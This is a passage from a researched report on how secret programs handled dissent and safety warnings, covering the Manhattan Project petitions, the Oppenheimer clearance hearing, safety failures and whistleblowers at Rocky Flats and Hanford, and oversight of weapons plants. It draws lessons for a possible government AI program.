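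The Army findings probably transfer best to a government AI program, since they depend on little more than rank, signatures and too many requirements, and such a program could easily have all three. If it asked researchers to certify more safety tests than they had time to run, some would probably sign off on tests they hadn't finished, and their managers might well know.

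## Scientists' dissent in the Manhattan Project and Oppenheimer's lost clearance

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is the closest historical case of researchers dissenting inside a classified weapons program. People who want a government AI program sometimes cite it as a model. In the summer of 1945, dozens of its scientists asked the government not to use the bomb against Japan without warning. Nine years later, the government revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, after a hearing in which his advice against a later weapon counted against him.

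### What compartments kept from the scientists

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. In *Reminiscences*, taped around 1960, Szilard (1968) described how restrictions on sharing information slowed the early work. The chemist Harold Urey was under orders not to discuss with Szilard or Enrico Fermi whether anyone could produce substantial amounts of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. By his account, no physicist in the United States could therefore tell the government that a uranium bomb was practical, and the work stayed a low priority until British scientists, who were freer to talk to one another, pointed out that it was. Szilard disliked the restrictions and was recalling events from twenty years earlier. If his account is right, secrecy delayed the program's recognition that a bomb was practical.

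By 1945 Szilard was chief physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. The scientists had built the bomb because they feared Germany would get one first, but Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard worried that using the bomb on Japan would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. He saw no point in raising this with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, and secrecy kept him from approaching anyone else in government below the president. Albert Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction to Franklin Roosevelt, although Szilard could tell Einstein only that there was trouble ahead. Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver his memorandum.

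Harry Truman's staff sent Szilard, Urey and a colleague to see James Byrnes in South Carolina. The three did not know why they were being sent to a private citizen. Truman had picked Byrnes as his representative on the Interim Committee, a group under Secretary of War Henry Stimson that was advising on the bomb's use. Szilard warned that the Soviet Union might soon have a bomb too. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard doubted that anyone could responsibly rule out large deposits of low-grade ore, but he did not persuade Byrnes, who also wanted to show Congress something for the $2 billion it had spent. Groves then complained that Szilard had committed a grave breach of security by handing Byrnes a secret document.

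### The Franck Report

Szilard recalled that Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, tried to calm the uproar by setting up a committee under the physicist James Franck. In *The Franck Report*, dated June 11, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

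The Franck Report argued that if countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an agreement needed. The United States should therefore first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If no agreement was possible, an arms race would begin as soon as the bomb became known, so the United States should delay revealing it while increasing its lead. Secrecy would not protect that lead for long because foreign scientists already understood the basic physics, and Franck and his colleagues guessed that other nations might catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949.

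The report went to Stimson's office, but it is unclear whether he read it. Franck traveled to Washington on June 12, and officials falsely told him Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that Compton questioned the recommendations in his covering memorandum but urged Stimson to study them. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, summarized the main arguments for him on June 26. By then the Interim Committee had twice recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, first on June 1, before Franck's committee had finished its report.

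When Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the report, asked to publish it in 1946, Army censors demanded eight changes. Wellerstein (2012) compared the versions in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* and found that some cuts protected technical information, such as American interest in thorium, while others were purely political. The censors removed a warning that a surprise attack could ruin the chance of an agreement. They also inked over a sentence in the original, which Wellerstein eventually deciphered. In it, the scientists feared that other nations would come to see the United States as a new Germany.

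### The petition and its route

By July Szilard no longer expected to change the decision and wanted the scientists' opposition on record. His first petition, dated July 3, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Some colleagues wanted milder wording. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed this version.

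Szilard recalled that the chemists in particular refused to sign the first version because they thought the only question was which course would save more lives. About a quarter of those who signed the second version held chemistry posts, so the new wording may have persuaded some of them. Szilard also sent copies to the project's sites at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* puts the total at more than 150 signatures and notes that Oppenheimer opposed the petition at Los Alamos.

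Several people, Franck above all, said they would sign only if the petition went through official channels. Szilard feared that someone would hold it back until the war was over, but he gave in. Franck's name is not among the 70 signatures. Szilard gave the petition to Compton on July 19, and on July 24 Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, and urged him to act quickly. Nichols delivered it to Groves on July 25, the day officials finalized the order to use the atomic bomb on Japan. Groves kept it until August 1, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Germany, about to sail home, and was still at sea when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6. The Interim Committee's secretary wrote in 1946 that forwarding the petition would have served no useful purpose, since the proper authorities had already settled the question.

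After Hiroshima, Szilard declassified the petition with the consent of the responsible officer in Chicago and told the White House that he planned to publish it. Groves had it reclassified as Secret. In a letter also stamped Secret, an intelligence officer gave the probable reason, which was that readers might conclude there had been dissent in the project. Szilard's editors date the final declassification to July 23, 1957. The project's 1945 definition of Secret included information that might injure the prestige of a government activity, whereas today's classification order bars secrecy meant to spare an agency embarrassment.

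On July 4, while the first petition was circulating, Groves also wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents. Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's petition online, found two later lists in the same archive file that mark each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date the person left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, but the lists don't show what happened to anyone on them.

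### The poll of Chicago scientists

Compton also had a colleague, Farrington Daniels, poll the laboratory's scientists in mid-July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 secret ballots:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to US forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
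| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States, with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Mitchell's count of more than 80 percent in favor of a demonstration requires adding the middle three options together. But nobody defined a "military demonstration in Japan", so some voters may have pictured an empty site and others a naval base. Only 13 percent chose an option that ruled out military use altogether. Compton told Nichols that he also preferred the most popular choice, although a month earlier he had joined in advising that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Either he had changed his mind or he saw no conflict between the two positions.

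### Whether access would have changed the decision

The officials who decided how to use the bomb did hear from scientists. The Interim Committee asked for advice from a scientific panel made up of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, dated June 16, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that their fellow scientists were divided, and fairly described the case for a demonstration. They rejected it because they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

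Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and had far better access than Szilard, but he also failed to change the plan. His *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (Bard, 1945) urged the government to give Japan two or three days' warning. Stimson later wrote that the common objective throughout the war had been to be the first to build an atomic weapon and use it. Officials who had worked toward that for years were unlikely to drop it because of a petition three weeks before the bombing.

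Access to Truman might have mattered. In his journal for July 25, he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and that soldiers and sailors, not women and children, would be hit. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues, against most scholars, that Truman sincerely believed this. On August 10, after the second bomb, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the bombing to stop because he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. If Wellerstein is right, the president did not know that the target was a city, though many people in the project did. He might not have learned this from Szilard's final petition, however. The first version referred to the destruction of Japanese cities, but the milder final version mentioned only "attacks by atomic bombs".

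The delay in Groves's office probably made little difference to the outcome, but it shows that one official could hold a message addressed to the president for a week and that the senders had no way of finding out.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, quit the project. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled hearing Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to go home to Britain. Security officers produced a file that accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were invented, and they let him leave on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

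Rotblat later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, but his departure put no pressure on the project at the time. When someone resigns in protest, the colleagues who stay usually learn that he thinks something is seriously wrong. The security officers made sure that Rotblat's colleagues did not learn this.

### Disputes over use and warnings about safety

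Szilard told Compton in a letter that the petition dealt only with the moral issue. The dispute was over whether to use the bomb, not whether it would work as designed, and a general could reasonably answer that elected leaders should decide that. A researcher who reports that a machine may fail, by contrast, shares a goal with the managers, who also want it to work. These disputes are therefore weak evidence about how a secret program would treat a technical safety warning.

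The project did receive at least one safety warning, and handled it much better. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos and later served on the Challenger commission, told the story in a lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know what they were making. The Army had told senior people there how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons and makes a much smaller amount dangerous. A visiting physicist found the plant storing uranium solution in ways that could have set off a chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger and told him to say, if the Army objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers knew how the material behaved. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes' thought, and engineers redesigned the plant.

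This is a single anecdote that Feynman told thirty years later, and he enjoyed telling stories. But it suggests that compartmentalization can create a hazard and that a warning can still get through quickly. Feynman had large advantages over Szilard, because the fix was cheap, the Army wanted the plant intact, and the director of the project's most important laboratory had sent him. A safety researcher who advised against deploying an AI system that its managers badly wanted would have evidence like Feynman's but a request closer to Szilard's.

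### The hearing that ended Oppenheimer's clearance

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee unanimously advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted that the existing design would work, did not want to divert material from ordinary atomic bombs, and objected morally to a weapon with no upper limit on its power. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

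In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Nichols, who had carried the petition to Groves in 1945 and was now the AEC's general manager, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but the letter also listed his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer asked for a hearing, which began in April 1954 before a three-member board. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when testimony became secret, while the AEC's lawyer was cleared and could surprise Oppenheimer with documents the defense had never seen.

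The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but it voted two to one against him. The majority gave four reasons: he had disregarded the requirements of the security system, he was susceptible to influence, he had been less than candid in his testimony, and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future work. On the last point, they accepted that he was entitled to his opinion but thought more enthusiasm from him would have started the program sooner.

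The AEC's commissioners upheld the result by four to one on June 29, 1954. The majority cited defects in Oppenheimer's character and his associations, and said it did not rely on his views about the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory, however, lists those views among the reasons for the decision, and notes that the decision had nothing to do with mishandling secrets. A security officer could have had honest doubts about Oppenheimer, who admitted that in 1943 he had lied to investigators about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviets. But the AEC already knew about that episode when it cleared him in 1947. The main changes since then were the political climate and the argument over the hydrogen bomb, so there is reason to doubt the majority's denial.

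In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC had used a flawed process that broke its own rules. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Oppenheimer Clearance Removal Vacated* points out that Granholm's statement did not mention the hydrogen bomb dispute.

The AEC could deny Oppenheimer access to secrets without proving, as a criminal prosecutor must, that he had done anything wrong. The board had to predict whether giving him access would be clearly consistent with national security, and any serious doubt counted against him. It could therefore call him loyal and discreet and still exclude him. Oppenheimer kept his job running a research institute in Princeton and could lecture on whatever he liked. But he could no longer read the secret reports he needed to give useful advice, and officials could not discuss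 them with him. The suspension had cut him off four months before the board heard any evidence.

Oppenheimer's clearance was due to expire the day after the commissioners voted, and they could have let it lapse. The ruling had little practical effect on him by then, but other government scientists could see that an adviser's past recommendations might end up in a letter of charges. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, protested at the hearing that no board should decide whether a man could serve his country because of strong opinions he had expressed. US law now forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in reprisal for a protected disclosure, but advice against building something usually doesn't count as one.

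## Rocky Flats and Hanford: secrecy and safety violations at nuclear weapons plants

The Atomic Energy Commission, which took away Oppenheimer's clearance, also owned the factories that made America's nuclear weapons. Hanford, beside the Columbia River in Washington State, produced plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s, including the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. From 1952 to 1989, Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into pits, the cores that trigger hydrogen bombs. Private companies ran both plants under contract.

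Most staff who raised concerns at Rocky Flats and Hanford warned about leaks, faulty equipment or accidental chain reactions, so these plants show better than Szilard's petition how a secret program treats technical warnings. But the plants had problems besides secrecy. The agency in charge judged its own safety, its contractors earned fees for output, and there was constant Cold War pressure to produce.

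### Why the operator was also the judge

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to build weapons, and later had it promote and license civilian nuclear power. In 1974 Congress broke up the agency. House Democrats attributed the breakup to the AEC's conflict of interest in both promoting and regulating the nuclear industry, in a letter described in American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation of civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to another new agency, which Congress folded into the Department of Energy in 1977.

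Congress had fixed the conflict for commercial power stations but left it in place at the plants that handled plutonium for bombs. It remains in the law today. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by an Energy Department official, quotes the Atomic Energy Act's description of the secretary of energy as "operator and regulator" of these facilities.

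Secrecy helped keep outside inspectors away, since anyone who inspected a pit factory might learn how many bombs the country could make. But the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) says the government shielded the plants from independent oversight to maximize production. The government could have given inspectors clearances, as it did with thousands of plant workers.

The contracts made matters worse. The government generally reimbursed contractors' costs, covered their liability for nuclear accidents and paid them a performance fee. A company could therefore lose money by falling behind on production, but the government would pay for most of the damage from a fire.

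### The Rocky Flats fires

On the night of September 11, 1957, two guards at Rocky Flats smelled burning rubber and found flames coming from a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. The Department of Energy's *The September 1957 Rocky Flats Fire* reports that scraps of plutonium had apparently ignited by themselves and set fire to the cabinets' Plexiglas walls. A fire department lieutenant wanted to use water, but a production supervisor and a radiation specialist at first refused, because water can help plutonium start a chain reaction. After carbon dioxide failed to put out the fire, firefighters used water safely, but unburned gases had already reached a bank of 620 flammable filters that kept plutonium inside the building. The exhaust system exploded, and dark smoke rose from the stack.

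Heat detectors in the filters should have sounded an alarm and shut off the fans, but someone had blocked the detectors earlier to "eliminate operating difficulties." The fans ran at high speed for about fifteen minutes and fed the fire.

The committee that investigated the fire consisted of officials from Dow Chemical, which ran the plant, and one fire engineer from the AEC. Its recommendations were sensible and included using flame-resistant filters and no longer building gloveboxes from flammable materials. But no member was independent of the organizations whose decisions had led to the fire, and outsiders could not check whether those organizations followed the advice.

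The public could not apply pressure either. Albright and O'Neill report in *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats* that neither residents nor the state government learned of a major plutonium release. The federal government had not even confirmed that the plant handled plutonium.

A worse fire followed in May 1969. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*, oily rags containing specks of plutonium ignited in a building that held 7,641 pounds of plutonium. The entry also mentions hundreds of smaller fires over the years. Firefighters kept the roof from burning through. General Edward Giller, a senior AEC official, told Congress in 1970 that a slightly bigger fire might have been impossible to contain and could have contaminated hundreds of square miles.

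The official in charge of planning for nuclear emergencies told the AEC's investigators that the plant needed no plans for damage outside its fence, because serious contamination beyond it was impossible. He added that the plant should not be where it was if such contamination were possible. He treated the plant's location near a large city as evidence that it was safe.

The Department of Energy records that after the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats, the AEC replaced flammable filters faster and paid for research on safer gloveboxes. The 1969 fire stayed mostly inside the building. Albright and O'Neill therefore go somewhat too far when they argue that the plant simply ignored the lessons of 1957 because of secrecy and the emphasis on production. But large amounts of flammable material were still there twelve years after investigators had warned about it. Self-regulation and production pressure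 are better explanations than classification, which does not explain the delay because the people who could have removed the material knew about the first fire. Secrecy mattered because it kept the state of Colorado and the plant's neighbors from demanding the changes.

After 1969, plant officials resisted admitting that plutonium had escaped, so independent scientists tested the soil themselves. Kristen Iversen says in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *A September 11th Catastrophe You’ve Probably Never Heard About* that the scientists found 400 to 1,500 times the normal amount of plutonium in places near the plant. The AEC then had to explain where it came from, and the public learned of the 1957 contamination thirteen years late. Much of the plutonium had come from a third source. Drums of contaminated oil had leaked into the soil outdoors for years, and the wind had carried the soil away.

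A long study for the state health department later found that the releases had posed little health risk to the general public, but it did not examine the plant's workers. The managers had no way of knowing in 1969 that the roof would hold, so the finding does not vindicate them.

### The FBI raid and the sealed report

Rocky Flats also produced ordinary hazardous waste, and for years the Energy Department maintained that federal hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants. A federal court rejected that position in 1984, in a case about a Tennessee plant. The ruling gave outside agencies grounds to oversee the weapons plants. At Rocky Flats, workers had put liquid waste in open ponds to evaporate, then mixed the sludge with cement to make blocks called "pondcrete." Many of the blocks never hardened properly, and they sat outdoors, where some fell apart.

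The FBI began investigating Rocky Flats in 1987, and on June 6, 1989, its agents raided the federally owned plant. Production stopped that November. A grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence to bring charges, spent more than two and a half years on the case and heard over 100 witnesses.

In March 1992 Rockwell International, which had run Rocky Flats since 1975, pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Critics of the deal pointed out that the company had earned more than this in performance bonuses at the plant. No individual faced charges. According to Calhoun's *Wake-up Call*, the jurors had wanted to indict eight employees of Rockwell and the Energy Department.

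The US attorney thought the evidence justified charges against the company but not against individuals, and refused to sign the jurors' indictments. The jurors had also written a report. Finesilver, the supervising judge, explains in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1993) why he would not release it in full. The law allowed grand juries to publish reports mainly about organized crime, and this one accused identifiable people who would never get a trial where they could clear their names. He released a heavily edited version in January 1993.

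By then a draft had leaked. According to Westword's *Gag Reflex*, it described an "ongoing criminal enterprise," and more than half of the jurors confirmed that the government had obstructed their work. In 1996 eighteen jurors asked the court for permission to speak publicly. After a closed hearing, nothing happened in the case for more than five years. A judge turned them down in 2004. In 2006, ten years after the jurors' request, the appeals court ruled in *In re: Special Grand Jury 89-2* (Hartz, 2006) that a court could hear it and sent the matter back for reconsideration.

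The jurors in this dispute were kept quiet by rules that protect witnesses and people who are never charged. Classification had little to do with it. The department was the company's customer as well as its supervisor, which explains the waste violations better than secrecy does, since many of them took place in the open air. Investigators for a House subcommittee reported in 1993 that prosecutors had been reluctant to charge individuals for conduct that the department's own culture had encouraged. If so, self-regulation helped cause the violations and later helped excuse them. Without the jurors' full evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the eight people should have stood trial.

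### Hanford and the Green Run

Hanford's reactors turned some of their uranium fuel into plutonium. To extract the plutonium, workers dissolved the fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine-131. The iodine settles on grass, gets into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, particularly in children. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution is to let the fuel sit for a few months before dissolving it.

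On the night of December 2, 1949, Hanford deliberately skipped this precaution. After the Soviet bomb test that August, the US Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, without the usual exhaust-cleaning equipment. Such fuel is called "green", so the experiment became known as the Green Run. It released around 8,000 curies of iodine-131, about twice what the planners had intended. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released about 20 curies. The weather was also worse than the planners wanted and kept much of the iodine in the region.

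Nobody warned Hanford's neighbors about the experiment. They learned of it in 1986, after local activists and journalists pressed for the site's records and the Energy Department released about 19,000 pages.

The Green Run is the clearest case at either plant of harm that depended on secrecy. The Air Force was testing a secret method of spying, and officials could not have told people to stop drinking the milk without explaining why. But the experiment accounted for only about 1 percent of the radioactive iodine Hanford released. A government-funded project to reconstruct the doses estimated the total at roughly 700,000 curies, most of it released between 1944 and 1947. Releases were larger in those years because the rush to make plutonium kept cooling times short and the plant had no filters that could trap iodine. By 1945, Hanford's own radiation specialists were measuring iodine on nearby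 vegetation, and they reported the hazard internally. Cooling times got longer and engineers later added filters, but secrecy kept the information from the families who were drinking the milk.

Secrecy also made the health effects harder to study. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle examined 3,440 people born near Hanford between 1940 and 1946, and found no sign that those with higher estimated doses had more thyroid disease. But to estimate the doses, they had to ask mothers and other relatives how much milk a child had drunk some forty years earlier. Errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect, so the study makes a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one. If the government had disclosed the releases in the 1940s, doctors could have measured the radioactivity in the children's thyroids directly.

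### The leaking tanks

Hanford stored the liquid left over from extracting plutonium in 177 underground tanks, which hold roughly 56 million gallons. The 149 oldest have a single steel wall, and the government has listed 67 of those as known or suspected to have leaked, losing about a million gallons in total.

The largest known leak, in 1973, shows how information can get lost even without classification. Tank T-106 lost about 115,000 gallons over roughly seven weeks. Technicians recorded the falling level throughout, but nobody responsible for the tank reviewed the readings until June. The AEC then announced the leak publicly. This was structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, because the contractor had made one person responsible for recording the readings and another for interpreting them.

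Pressure to produce plutonium had filled the tanks, because the plant needed somewhere to put the waste. Self-regulation affected how officials described the danger. For years they maintained that the soil would hold the leaked waste well above the groundwater, and the Energy Department acknowledged only in 1997 that some had reached the groundwater. An outside regulator with its own test wells might have found the contamination sooner.

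### Three people who raised concerns at Hanford

Casey Ruud audited safety for Rockwell, which ran much of Hanford as well as Rocky Flats. In the mid-1980s he inspected the two Hanford plants where workers extracted and finished plutonium, and reported serious defects, including weak controls against accidental chain reactions. His managers did little, and the audits eventually reached the *Seattle Times*. Both plants shut down in October 1986, the month the newspaper reported his findings. The publicity may not have been the only cause, because workers had also just broken a rule meant to prevent a chain reaction. Ruud testified to Congress. Westinghouse, which replaced Rockwell at Hanford in 1987, laid him off in 1988, and his complaint to the Labor Department was still in dispute almost a decade later.

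Ruud found problems and documented them, as his job required. His warnings failed at the fourth step, when managers had to act. Secrecy made it easier for Rockwell not to act, because outsiders could not ordinarily see what its auditors found. But the managers who read the audits had full access to the facts, and had to weigh them against production targets.

Ed Bricker, who operated equipment in Hanford's plutonium finishing plant, complained about unsafe conditions to his supervisors and then to congressional investigators. Security staff opened a file on him called "Special Item: Mole" and kept him under surveillance. Managers questioned his mental health. He sued, and the contractors settled with him in the 1990s.

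The security apparatus harmed Bricker directly. An ordinary factory might also have harassed him, but it would not usually have had counterintelligence staff trained to see someone who talks to outsiders as a possible spy. Groves had similarly looked for evidence against Szilard in 1945. A classified AI program would also need a security office, which would have good reason to watch for leaks. Its staff could easily mistake a researcher who contacts Congress for one who is passing secrets to a competitor.

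Walter Tamosaitis's case began in 2010, long after plutonium production had ended and most of the secrecy had lifted. He managed research for URS, a subcontractor to Bechtel, on a plant that would turn Hanford's tank waste into glass. He warned that the plant's mixing vessels might not keep the waste moving. Solids could then settle and trap explosive hydrogen or collect enough plutonium for a chain reaction. Bechtel stood to earn a multimillion-dollar fee if it declared the mixing problem solved by the end of June. Tamosaitis brought a list of about 50 unresolved issues to a meeting around the deadline. Bechtel's project manager complained to URS in an email that Tamosaitis was "killing us", and on July 2 URS removed him from the project. URS later gave him a basement office and little to do, and laid him off in 2013.

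URS denied that it had punished Tamosaitis. A trial judge threw out his lawsuit, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that he had enough evidence against URS to go before a jury. The next year AECOM, which had bought URS, settled for $4.1 million. In 2016 Bechtel and AECOM, without admitting liability, paid $125 million to resolve government claims that they had charged for substandard work and used federal money for lobbying. Tamosaitis was one of three whistleblowers behind the case. The department had halted construction of the plant's most troublesome building in 2012, partly because of the mixing problem, so his concerns were at least serious enough to require years of further testing.

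A company can evidently sideline a safety expert without official secrecy or a Cold War, since a deadline with a fee attached was enough here. Declassifying more of a program's work would not, alone, remove that incentive. But openness made a large difference afterward, because Tamosaitis could describe the defect to reporters and to Congress, and his lawyers could put the company's emails before a court. If the mixing vessels had been classified, he might have lost his job in the same way and had far less chance of proving why.

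### Section 211 and the audits of reprisal

The main law that protects nuclear workers is section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. Congress wrote the original version in 1978 with civilian reactors in mind, and in 1992 amended it to explicitly cover employees of the Energy Department's contractors. The amendment came too late to spare Ruud and Bricker years of uncertainty, and it left out contractors in the Navy's reactor program.

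The law forbids employers to punish workers who report a nuclear safety violation, refuse to take part in one, or testify about one. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This demanding standard favors the worker. Since 2005, workers have also been able to take a case to federal court if the department has not decided it within a year, as Tamosaitis did.

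Section 211 mostly compensates workers after the event. A worker who wins a complaint gets back pay or a job, but no court orders a safety fix such as redesigning a mixing vessel. The law does bar the Energy Department from delaying action on a serious hazard while a complaint is pending. But it covers only nuclear safety, so an AI researcher at one of the department's laboratories could not rely on it when reporting a dangerous model.

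GAO found in 2016 that the Department of Energy rarely penalized contractors for reprisal, and had issued two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. The record at Hanford alone makes it hard to believe that there were so few notices because reprisal was rare. Contractors had also assessed for themselves whether their staff felt free to raise concerns, using methods that tended to give flattering results.

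URS had fired Donna Busche, who managed nuclear safety at the glass plant and had also raised concerns. In 2014, the department's inspector general could not determine whether this was reprisal. The investigation relied on the contractors for evidence about their own conduct, and Bechtel and URS withheld thousands of documents, citing legal privilege rather than classification.

### An outside board without the power to give orders

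Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give the weapons plants an outside critic. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) attributes the decision to the waning of the Cold War and to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which led lawmakers to doubt that the Energy Department could police itself. The Safety Board is meant to have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. About 110 staff, including resident inspectors at five sites, support the members and oversee roughly 100 facilities.

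The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can publish formal recommendations, which the secretary of energy must answer in writing, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant, and the operator makes the final decision. The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, people and information. This arrangement is meant to solve the problem of secrecy by giving cleared experts access and having them report as much as they can in public.

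Tamosaitis wrote to the Safety Board two weeks after losing his post. In response, its investigators interviewed 45 witnesses. In June 2011 the Board concluded that managers at the glass plant, including the department's own, had discouraged technical dissent, and it recommended improving the plant's safety culture. The Board could not give Tamosaitis his job back, but the secretary had to respond publicly to its recommendation. The department accepted the recommendation but disputed some of the findings. In 2012 the department's own safety office reported that many staff at the plant were reluctant to raise concerns.

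The Safety Board has since become much weaker. In January 2025 it fell below the three members it needs for a quorum. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reports that acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended that October, which left Patricia Lee as the only member. Technical staff can still inspect, but GAO was told that without a quorum the Safety Board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. The president and the Senate can therefore stop it from doing either by leaving seats empty, without repealing any law.

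Access deteriorated soon afterward:

| Date | What the Safety Board told Congress or the department |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The department has denied no requests in six months |
| January 2026 | There are still no formal denials, but responses are late |
| April 2026 | The department should answer overdue requests and explain a March 10 memorandum |
| July 2026 | The department has explicitly denied eight requests in six months |

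The first entry comes from Summers (2025), the second from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), and the third from Lee (2026). The Safety Board's July 2026 report to Congress called the difficulties the most significant in its history. Board staff had lost access to a regular call on which sites shared safety problems, and to schedules for hazardous experiments in Nevada. They also could not review the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at the Pantex plant in Texas.

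Officials said that material was "pre-decisional", that it was for internal use, or that it was outside the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's remit. None of the reasons quoted in the report was that the board's staff lacked a clearance or that the information was too secret for them. Some of the objections may be fair, since certain meetings did cover buildings outside the board's jurisdiction, but its staff had attended one series of those meetings for a decade. An agency that regulates itself can use ordinary administrative means to shut out an overseer with full clearance.

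Workers also lose out when the department does not answer the Safety Board. In October 2025 the board finished an investigation prompted by Pantex workers' allegations about the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe. It identified 19 possible improvements and asked the department, which had the power to make them, to respond by April 15, 2026. By July the board had received no answer.

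The public can also see less than before. The Safety Board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports while it works with the department on a review of sensitive information, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Here secrecy, or at least caution about sensitive information, directly limits oversight.

Meanwhile the department is increasing production and loosening its rules. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and canceled four. The department says this replaces procedural compliance with accountability for results. In November, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund the department, asked its inspector general to investigate. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026),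 they object that the changes weaken safety protections, end standardized injury reporting and remove formal ways of resolving disputes. Three days later, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Safety Board still could not get full access to the Nevada site. It's too early to say whether accidents will increase.

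## Whistleblower channels in US intelligence agencies

Walter Tamosaitis could take his warning about Hanford to the public, but an intelligence officer who finds a serious problem in a classified operation can lawfully tell very few people. The US intelligence community, which has 18 agencies and offices and roughly 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel, has its own channels for such reports. Staff on a classified AI program might have to use the same channels, depending on which agency ran it.

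### How the law developed

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees but excludes those in the intelligence agencies. Congress passed a separate law for them in 1998. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, explains that it created a secure route to Congress but offered no protection from punishment for using it. The protection came later, in stages:

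| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act | Lets employees and contractors send an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general |
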